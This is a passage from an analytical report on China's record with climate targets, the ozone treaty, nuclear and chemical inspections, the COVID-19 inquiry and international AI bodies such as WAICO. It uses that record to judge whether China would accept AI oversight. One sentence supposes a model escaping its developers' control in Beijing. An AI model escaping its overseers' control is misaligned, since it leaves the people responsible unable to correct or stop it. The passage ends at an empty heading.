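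The revision is convenient for the 2030 pledge. By 2020 carbon intensity had fallen to 51.6 per cent of its 2005 level. If it fell by another 17.7 per cent by 2025, and then by the 17 per cent that the new plan requires, it would be about 65 per cent below the 2005 level, almost exactly as promised. With the old figure of 12.4 per cent for the cut between 2020 and 2025, the total cut would be only 62 or 63 per cent. The calculation is rough because it joins two measures, but it shows how the new figures let Beijing set an easier target without giving up its promise.

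Chinese leaders evidently care about being seen to deliver. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the five-year plan had noted that Xi's personal backing would make it awkward to miss the 2030 goals. A government indifferent to its reputation could have reported the shortfall. But concern for reputation led to better-looking figures at least as readily as it led to lower emissions.

UN rules let China define its own target but require it to report its methods. Its next transparency report is due by the end of 2026. Myllyvirta could already find the gap because China still publishes its fuel consumption and industrial output. The official compute figures are harder for outsiders to check, because the ministry also seems to have changed its unit without saying so and publishes far less of the underlying data.

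### The banned gas over Shandong

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a better test of enforcement because it has binding limits and someone in China broke them. It phased out chemicals that destroy ozone, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Developing countries also got extra time, and the treaty restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out. The worldwide ban on producing CFC-11 took effect in 2010.

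From about 2013, however, global emissions of the gas rose when they should have been falling. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, looked for the source in four steps:

1. They took frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations of CFC-11 spiked whenever polluted air passed over.
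2. They compared these with stations elsewhere. Those in Europe, North America and Australia showed no sign of rising emissions nearby, while the Asian spikes had grown since 2012.
3. They used weather data and computer models to trace where the air in each spike had come from.
4. They estimated which pattern of emissions on the ground best matched the measurements.

Eastern China's emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, roughly double the earlier level. New, unreported production probably caused the increase, which came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* attributes 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China.

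The measurements could not show which industry was responsible. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the authorities had closed some illegal plants.

Emissions then fell quickly. By 2019 eastern China was releasing about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, about 10,000 less than in 2014–2017 and slightly below the level before the rise. Measurements from the same two stations showed that emissions of related chemicals, which can leak during CFC-11 production, had started falling one or two years earlier. Some producers may therefore have stopped before scientists announced the global rise in May 2018. Public exposure probably contributed to the fall in emissions but may not fully explain it.

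The episode is encouraging because foreign scientists found the violation without China's permission and Chinese officials acted against it. But thousands of tonnes of a banned chemical escaped each year from industrial provinces near Beijing before the state stopped it, so even a government with wide powers may not know what its companies are doing. Detection also depended on monitoring stations that happened to be downwind. The scientists wrote in The Conversation (2019) that the global network for detecting regional emissions has shortcomings, and nobody has located the source of much of the remaining increase.

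Beijing would find frontier AI developers easier to police than foam factories, because there are only a few and regulators already know them. The bigger worry is that officials might approve of a secret AI project, whereas they gained little from illegal foam.

### Promises and interests

China's climate commitments have usually had four things in common. China set its own targets or, under Kyoto, had none. The targets left room for economic growth. Meeting them also benefited China at home, since wind, solar and electric cars reduce fuel imports and air pollution and support a large export industry, and the extra electricity now also supplies data centres. Finally, outsiders could review China's reports but not inspect its power plants.

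A sceptic can reasonably conclude from this record that China puts its national interest ahead of its promises. China agreed to do what it already wanted to do, turned back to coal when electricity ran short, and changed its measure when it missed a target. The sceptic would expect Beijing to set aside any AI limit that kept it from something it badly wanted, as it did with its promise to control coal.

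The alternative reading is that well-designed agreements work through national interest. China built 2,000 gigawatts of wind and solar power without diplomats forcing it to. International targets gave its officials a long-term goal, and the prospect of a world market gave its manufacturers a reason to expand. Cheap Chinese panels then made it cheaper for other countries to keep their own climate promises. An agreement that relied on goodwill alone would probably have achieved much less.

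The climate record fits both readings, but the ozone treaty helps in choosing between them. China accepted binding limits that it did not write, so it can accept more than targets it sets for itself. The treaty made compliance easier by offering money, extra time and usable substitutes, and staying out meant restrictions on trade. Under these conditions, China joined and eventually enforced the rules. The coal episode was the opposite case, because China's promise had no numerical target and keeping it required large sacrifices at home.

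The energy record therefore suggests that, under AI oversight, China would prefer to report on itself, would ask for special treatment or compensation, and would take advantage of loose definitions. It doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion that China would refuse oversight altogether, but climate policy has barely tested whether China would admit inspectors.

### The American record

National interest has shaped American climate policy at least as much as China's, and the United States has been far more willing to abandon climate agreements. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), which opposed any agreement that bound industrialised countries without also setting specific commitments for developing ones in the same period. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate. In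 March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would harm the American economy, according to the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001).

Treasury Secretary Bessent's objection to an AI pause, that China would not pause too, follows the same reasoning. It was a fair point about Kyoto. The Senate predicted that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of the industrialised world as early as 2015, and China's growth did much to bring that about. But China accepted self-set targets from 2009, and American policy did not become steadier in return:

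| Date | US action |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Joins the Paris Agreement |
| November 2020 | Leaves it |
| February 2021 | Rejoins |
| January 2025 | Gives notice of a second withdrawal |
| January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |
| February 2026 | Gives notice that it is leaving the UN climate convention of 1992, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris |

The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) gives the dates of the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, and its 2026 notice of the same name gives 27 February 2027 as the date the country will leave the UN climate convention. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US exit, no other country has announced that it will leave the convention. The decision was announced in a presidential memorandum on organisations and treaties "contrary to the interests of the United States". Simon Stiell, the UN's climate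 chief, replied that the climate treaties were "entirely in its national interests", according to UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026).

US climate policy could soon reverse again. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that the US government stayed away from the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, but Democratic politicians who had just won the midterm elections attended and promised to rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility".

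A country can leave a climate treaty and still see its emissions fall. American emissions have fallen since 2005, largely because cheap gas replaced coal, while China's have risen a great deal. The Kyoto Protocol would also have required the United States to make a real cut but required none from China, so it was easier for China to stay in.

The two countries have let their partners down in different ways, and an AI agreement would need to guard against both. The United States has withdrawn from agreements openly, with months or years of notice, usually after a change of president, while China has stayed in them and quietly adjusted its figures. Fixed definitions and independent measurement would help prevent such adjustments, but would not stop a new American president from withdrawing. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to ask for concessions that the United States could not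 easily take back.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Foreign scientists can measure greenhouse and ozone-depleting gases that drift across borders, but AI training gives off nothing comparable. Satellites can spot a large data centre and its power lines, and heat or electricity use may show how busy it is, but none of this shows whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An oversight body would need information from inside the building or from the chips.

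Outside measurement of emissions also has limits. CFC-11 is fairly easy to trace because it has no natural source. CO2 comes from forests, soils and oceans as well as from burning fuel, so Myllyvirta's quarterly estimates start from Chinese statistics and commercial data. Estimates of China's emissions therefore depend partly on China's cooperation, which makes climate more like AI than it first appears. AI would still be much harder to monitor, because a government could hide the purpose of a training run much more easily than hundreds of millions of tonnes of coal.

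Cheating on an AI agreement could also bring a larger reward than cheating on a climate agreement. A country that burns more coal than it promised saves money or avoids blackouts, but does not gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. A country that secretly trained a much stronger AI model might gain one, particularly if the model could speed up further research. Beijing and Washington could each tolerate some cheating on climate, but they could not be as tolerant of it on AI.

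*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how quickly a country could secretly catch up during a hypothetical pause in AI development if it started six months behind the leader. At first, catching up would take 12 months, because the follower relies heavily on knowledge spillover from the leader, which has stopped advancing. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. These figures rest on assumptions about a future period of rapid progress, not measurements of today's industry. Even so, they are far shorter than the six years between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the study that traced it to eastern China. The ozone layer could recover from that delay, but a leading country might not be able to recover from a similar delay in detecting secret AI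 development.

Agreement on AI is easier than agreement on climate in some ways. Climate change involves nearly 200 countries, each tempted to leave emissions cuts to the others, whereas two countries dominate frontier AI. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more readily when they are few and share a large stake. AI could also harm China sooner. China bears only part of the harm from its own CO2, spread over many decades, but a model that escaped its developers' control in Beijing might do its first damage there. If Chinese leaders came to believe that, they would have a more direct interest in restraint than they have in cutting emissions.

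Climate policy gave China an enormous business in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, and the ozone treaty gave chemical companies substitutes to sell. A ban on the most powerful AI models would create no comparable industry, so China would have less to gain commercially. The nearest equivalent may be the cheaper models behind the "AI Plus" plan, which Chinese companies could still sell at home and abroad.

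## How has China behaved in arms control and under international inspection?

China has accepted foreign inspection of some nuclear sites since 1989 and of its chemical industry since 1997. It has never let outsiders inspect its nuclear forces, and it refuses to negotiate limits on them while the American and Russian arsenals are several times larger.

### How the IAEA works, and for whom

People who want an inspectorate for AI often take the IAEA as their model. Its powers come mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must accept safeguards, as Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* sets out. In those countries the system works as follows:

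1. The government declares its nuclear material and sites, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves them.
2. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.
3. If the country has also signed an Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit places it has not declared, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.
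4. If the agency cannot confirm that the material is still in peaceful use, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

The third step exists because the original system failed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq built nuclear facilities without declaring them, and inspectors had no right to look beyond the sites it had declared. The agency wrote the Additional Protocol in response, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021).

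The five nuclear-weapon states have none of these duties. They make "voluntary offers", in which each government lists civilian sites it is willing to open and the IAEA picks some of them. China's terms are in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). China can add or remove sites as it sees fit. It can also withdraw nuclear material from an inspected site by notifying the agency, which ends safeguards on that material. The agency needs China's consent for each inspector it sends.

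China has an Additional Protocol and often mentions that it was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force. But the James Martin Center points out that China's version gives inspectors no physical access to any facility. China only has to report its nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that lack nuclear weapons. The American protocol allows visits only to civilian facilities, and a "National Security Exclusion" lets the United States keep inspectors away from anything it considers sensitive.

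The agency uses even these limited rights sparingly, because catching the five powers making bombs would serve no purpose. China has offered 30 facilities for safeguards, according to *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In 2019 the agency applied safeguards at three Chinese sites (a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant) and at one storage facility in the United States, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace.

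An AI treaty that copied this system would give inspectors the least access to the countries that train nearly all frontier models. Inspectors could search data centres in Brazil or Norway, but China and the United States would be treated like the nuclear-weapon states and could choose what to show them.

China's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency lets the agency study especially sensitive design documents on Chinese premises without taking copies away. A similar rule could protect AI companies' trade secrets. China and the agency also jointly worked out how to safeguard a new type of gas-cooled reactor. Inspectors of AI data centres would likewise have to invent many of their methods, and involving Chinese engineers would help.

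### Joining late, on good terms

For its first two decades as a nuclear power, China stayed out of arms control and international inspection and denounced the NPT as a superpower monopoly. It joined the IAEA in 1984, when it was starting to build nuclear power stations and wanted foreign technology. In 1985, a Chinese delegate, Zhou Ping, surprised the agency's annual conference by offering to open some civilian sites to inspection. Until then, China had been the only one of the five nuclear powers with no site under safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*.

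| Commitment | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA membership | 1984 | 1957 |
| Safeguards agreement in force | 1989 | 1980 |
| NPT membership | 1992 | 1970 |
| Additional Protocol in force | 2002 | 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention ratified | 1997 | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified | Signed 1996, not ratified |

By the time China joined the NPT, the treaty's terms favoured it. China could keep its weapons, while neighbours such as Japan and South Korea had to do without them. China's accession therefore shows that it will join an unequal regime that favours it, but provides little evidence about whether it would open its own most valuable facilities to inspectors.

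### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for equal inspection because it has no privileged class of members. Every member must declare and destroy its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, since many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. China became a founding member in 1997. It declared former weapons facilities, and OPCW inspectors have regularly visited plants in its very large chemical industry since then.

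Chemical plants, like AI data centres, are mostly commercial, and their owners have secrets to protect. In both, inspectors have to establish that a legitimate business is not also doing something forbidden. China found inspections of its chemical plants tolerable. It also gained from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the many chemical shells its army left in China in 1945.

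The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand at short notice for any site in another member country. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. American officials have said in recent years that they cannot certify China's compliance, because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses. Routine inspections have not settled that suspicion, and the United States has not demanded a challenge inspection over it.

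### The test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last declared nuclear test. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including China and the United States. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. China has not ratified it either, although it says it supports the treaty's early entry into force.

China has helped to build the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network. It agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, and has completed all of them except one station near Beijing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It has been the second-largest contributor to the treaty's budget since 2020. But PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, cites a 2020 US State Department report that China had blocked the test-ban organisation's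 access to its seismic sensors.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, accused China of cheating by carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). American officials put the yield of the 2020 explosion at about 10 tons, which is tiny for a nuclear weapon.

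The public evidence is inconclusive. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, neither supports nor disproves the charge, and found no record of a seismic event at the test site that day. China denies testing. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited a statement by the head of the test-ban organisation that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). However, the network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons, so it could have missed a smaller test.

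The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which might settle the matter, but only once it is in force. Neither Beijing nor Washington has ratified it, so these inspections cannot take place. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said at a UN event in October that the treaty's checks were unfit for detecting very small tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

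The same article describes quiet talks between the two governments in 2026. CNN reported that they had discussed visits to each other's test sites and that China had proposed visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing any. If China did make the offer, it would be the most significant opening in its nuclear record, but the only evidence so far is a single disputed news report.

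### Nuclear talks and the smaller arsenal

By most estimates China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, counting retired ones. Beijing cites this gap to explain why it will not join three-way negotiations on reductions. In its April 2026 report on the NPT, the Foreign Ministry wrote that asking China to take part at this stage was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" and that the two countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first.

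Capping nuclear arsenals at current levels, or cutting them by equal percentages, would leave China permanently behind. Disclosure is also riskier for the smaller power, because an enemy who knows where a few hundred warheads are might hope to destroy them all in a first strike. China supports negotiating a treaty to end production of material for bombs, but it is the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that has not declared a halt of its own. A halt now would likewise freeze its stock far below the American and Russian ones.

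The argument will lose force if China's arsenal keeps growing. Yeaw told a conference in Geneva that China might reach parity within four or five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. That estimate seems high, since the Pentagon's published forecast has been for more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, compared with an American stockpile of roughly 3,700. If China came close to parity and still refused to negotiate, its appeal to fairness would look like an excuse.

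China has also suspended talks that did not require it to limit its arsenal. The Chinese and American governments met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, for the first time in years, but Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It had also suspended climate talks in 2022. Some technical contacts continued. By the end of 2025 the two countries had held 39 consultations on a joint nuclear security centre in Beijing, where they train people to protect nuclear material from theft.

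The American record is no more encouraging. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in early 2026. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits, and his administration said a new agreement should include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). New START and its predecessors had let each country inspect the other's missile bases. An AI agreement between two rivals would require inspections more like these than the IAEA's, and China has never taken part in anything like them with the United States.

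On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", in the words of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no date for it, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the declaration did not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found a hint of movement in the statement Xi released for the meeting, which did not repeat his usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, though he may have left it out to be polite as host. Trump said on the morning of the meeting that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. If his account is accurate, China has at least started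 to discuss terms for limiting its arsenal.

China is more willing to take measures that reveal little. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it told the United States and Russia in advance when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries around an abandoned nuclear plant near Chongqing that it had never finished building.

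### The inquiry into the origins of COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) has no inspectorate. Its member states must report dangerous outbreaks, but its experts need a government's permission to investigate one. When Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in April 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, beef and wine, though it officially gave other reasons.

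An international team assembled by the WHO reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the Covid-19 outbreak began. It stayed for four weeks, two of them in quarantine, and worked jointly with Chinese scientists. The team asked for the raw records of 174 early patients but received only summaries. It spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related viruses, and judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". When the team's report came out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed further investigation.

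That July the WHO proposed a second phase, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a Chinese vice minister of health, rejected the plan as disrespectful of common sense and arrogant towards science. Four years later, a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or full information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and on safety at the city's laboratories. The Chinese government says it shared what it had and that investigators should now look in other countries, including the United States.

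Any government might have been defensive. American politicians were already blaming China and talking of compensation, and the team was investigating a catastrophe that had started on Chinese soil. But AI inspectors might face the same defensiveness after a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory. They would need computer logs and internal messages within days, and the laboratory's owners and local officials would have strong reasons to withhold them. A right of access that China had accepted before the accident would be much more useful than a request for permission afterwards.

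### Military AI

China calls for restraint in military AI, but its concrete proposals are narrow. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" systems. To meet its definition, a weapon had to be impossible to switch off once started, among other criteria, and few armed forces would want such a weapon.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. None of the declarations is binding, and the two leading powers have drifted away from them:

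| Summit | Declaration | Countries endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis by RSIS, a Singapore research school. The last figure comes from the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Eighty-five countries attended the Spanish summit. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), delegates blamed the poor result partly on tension between the United States and Europe, so the fall in support was not only about AI.

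The text that China declined to sign in Seoul included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi affirmed the same principle with President Biden. China evidently did not object strongly to the idea, and may have preferred to agree on it with Washington as an equal rather than sign a text that American allies had drafted. However, RSIS also reports that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

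In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass and Chan write that neither government is likely to accept binding limits on its own military AI at this stage, but that Xi may still want official talks to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Sun (2026) takes a similar view in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, an article from China's Tsinghua University. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and expects little mutual transparency soon, so he recommends building on agreed principles before attempting substantive military talks.

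### When does China accept inspection?

China has usually accepted outside checks when its rivals accepted the same ones and the agreement did not lock it into an inferior position. The chemical weapons treaty meets both conditions. So does a 1997 agreement in which China, Russia and three Central Asian states limited their troops along their shared borders and agreed to inspect one another's forces there. That agreement shows that Beijing does not object to foreign military inspectors on principle. China has refused to join nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia or to halt production of bomb material, because either would lock it into an inferior position.

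Several cases do not fit this pattern. China signed the nuclear test ban even though it had conducted about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the treaty fixed China in an inferior position. Concern for its reputation probably outweighed the military disadvantage, and China has kept a way out by not ratifying the treaty. In 2024 China broke off nuclear talks over Taiwan, although the talks put both sides on an equal footing and committed it to nothing. The COVID-19 inquiry did not threaten China's strategic position either, but the prospect of blame was an obstacle to China's cooperation.

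A sceptic could argue that China accepts inspection of what it can do without and refuses it for what it considers vital, whether or not the terms are equal. Chemical weapons were of little military use to China because it already had nuclear ones, so it gave up almost nothing by opening its chemical plants. The 1997 border agreement counts against this explanation, because troops on the Russian border had been vital to China for decades. But relations with Moscow were improving by then, and both armies wanted to move soldiers elsewhere.

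The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If China's cooperation depends on equal treatment, it might admit inspectors to its largest data centres, provided that they also visited American ones and that the limits did not preserve the American lead in chips. If its cooperation depends on military value, equal terms would not be enough once Chinese leaders saw frontier models as weapons. They would then be more likely to offer what they offer the IAEA, a list of civilian sites that they can change whenever they like.

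## What international AI bodies has China proposed, joined or founded?

Since 2023 China has signed most of the broad international statements on AI, joined the UN's new AI bodies and founded an organisation, WAICO. These work through talks, research, standards or training, and none can inspect a data centre or stop a company from training a model. China's conduct in them is therefore much better evidence of whether it would cooperate with milder levels of oversight than of whether it would cooperate with an inspectorate.

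### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. It is a short statement of principles, most of which Chinese diplomats have repeated since. Beijing asked for equal rights for all countries to develop AI, help for poorer ones, tests graded by level of risk, and AI that always stays under human control. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that disrupt the supply chain. This was clearly aimed at the US, whose Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls the day before.

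In the same text, China supported discussions within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI. This is the main basis for the claim that Beijing has wanted global rules since 2023. But the text did not describe the institution's powers, which could have ranged from hosting conferences to sending inspectors. The choice of the UN is more informative, because developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote, and China has a veto in the Security Council.

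### Bletchley and the later summits

Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union at a summit in England. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. They created no organisation and accepted no specific duties, but the summit resulted in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi joined its advisory panel as China's representative.

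On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading AI companies that states should help test new models before release. China was also not a founder of the network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the EU formed in November 2024 to compare their testing methods.

Xu (2025), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, calls Bletchley and similar processes partial and often exclusionary. The complaint is fair about the testing network but less fair about the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where Chinese officials attended the ministers' session and chose not to sign the closing statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to endorse. That statement mostly covered access and development, with little on dangerous capabilities.

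The Chinese company Zhipu went further than its government in Seoul, where it joined 15 other AI companies in promising to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. Two years later, it published the open-weight model that can build complete cyber exploits. Either Zhipu did not consider that ability an intolerable risk or the promise did not stop it from releasing the model, and nobody had the authority to make it explain which.

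### Two resolutions and a panel

The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China. The US resolution, passed in March, urged governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to help poorer countries benefit from it. The Chinese resolution, passed in July, focused on training, infrastructure and technology for developing countries. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which in Chinese diplomacy means one without export controls aimed at China.

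China and the United States co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI, and both passed without a vote. Neither government gave up much, since General Assembly resolutions are not binding and both texts leave out military AI. Still, the two governments were able to agree on wording during their dispute over chips.

China then formed a group of friendly countries at the UN with Zambia to build support for its resolution. In September 2025, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a political and security group whose members include China, Russia, India and Pakistan, also welcomed the resolution in a statement published by GMT8 Press (2025). Its members supported a "core role" for the UN in decisions on AI, but with due regard for their own priorities and domestic laws. A government could refuse an inspection on those grounds without contradicting the statement.

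On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which set up two permanent bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua reported that Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, a group of developing countries, said AI's benefits depended on a fair and inclusive international framework that respected sovereignty. Denmark welcomed the new bodies on behalf of the EU.

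The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two. China has two: Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. China voted for the appointments in February 2026. The United States voted against them because it rejects a UN role in governing AI, although it also has two experts on the panel.

In the summary of its July 2026 preliminary report, the panel promised to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. It relies on existing research and cannot compel governments or companies to hand over information. This limits what it can learn about China in particular, because Chinese companies publish little about the dangerous abilities of their models. The panel would be a better test of Beijing's attitude if it asked Chinese laboratories for unpublished safety results.

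The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings but do not make binding decisions. It meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. China's support for both bodies is consistent with what it asked for in 2023, but neither is the institution "to govern AI" that the Initiative mentioned.

### The Action Plan of 2025

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). He called for a global framework with rules that most countries would accept (Digital Watch, *China issues action plan for global AI governance*). The government presented the proposal as a continuation of Xi's 2023 Initiative, and Cao (2025) also linked the two in *Nation boosts global AI governance*.

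The Action Plan that China published at the conference has 13 parts. Most concern development, such as building data centres, sharing data, saving energy and using AI in industry and public services. In the one part about safety, China proposed systems for testing AI risks and ways for countries to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. The incident channel that the US and China agreed on 14 months later would fit that description. China also backed the UN panel and Dialogue, which the General Assembly had not yet approved.

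The Action Plan contains no limits on training and no inspections. In 2023 Beijing wanted talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI, but the organisation Li proposed was for cooperation, and China did not wait for the UN to create it. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

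Xi promoted the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By June 2026 Chinese officials were stepping up preparations for it, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### The founding of WAICO

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Some governments sent senior officials, including the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

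On 30 and 31 July, eight more countries signed, most through their ambassadors in Beijing. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors standard-setting in China.

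| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
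| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. The estimate is generous on population, since they have about 3.3 billion people, or 40 per cent of the world total. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the group's population.

One more country had signed by November, bringing the number of founding members to 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Both that article and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision without reservations. The organisation was still preparing for full operations.

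China ratified the WAICO agreement in under four months, whereas it has left the nuclear test ban treaty unratified for 30 years. Beijing wanted its own organisation to succeed, and it risked little by ratifying because the agreement does not threaten anything that China's armed forces or AI companies do.

### What WAICO can do

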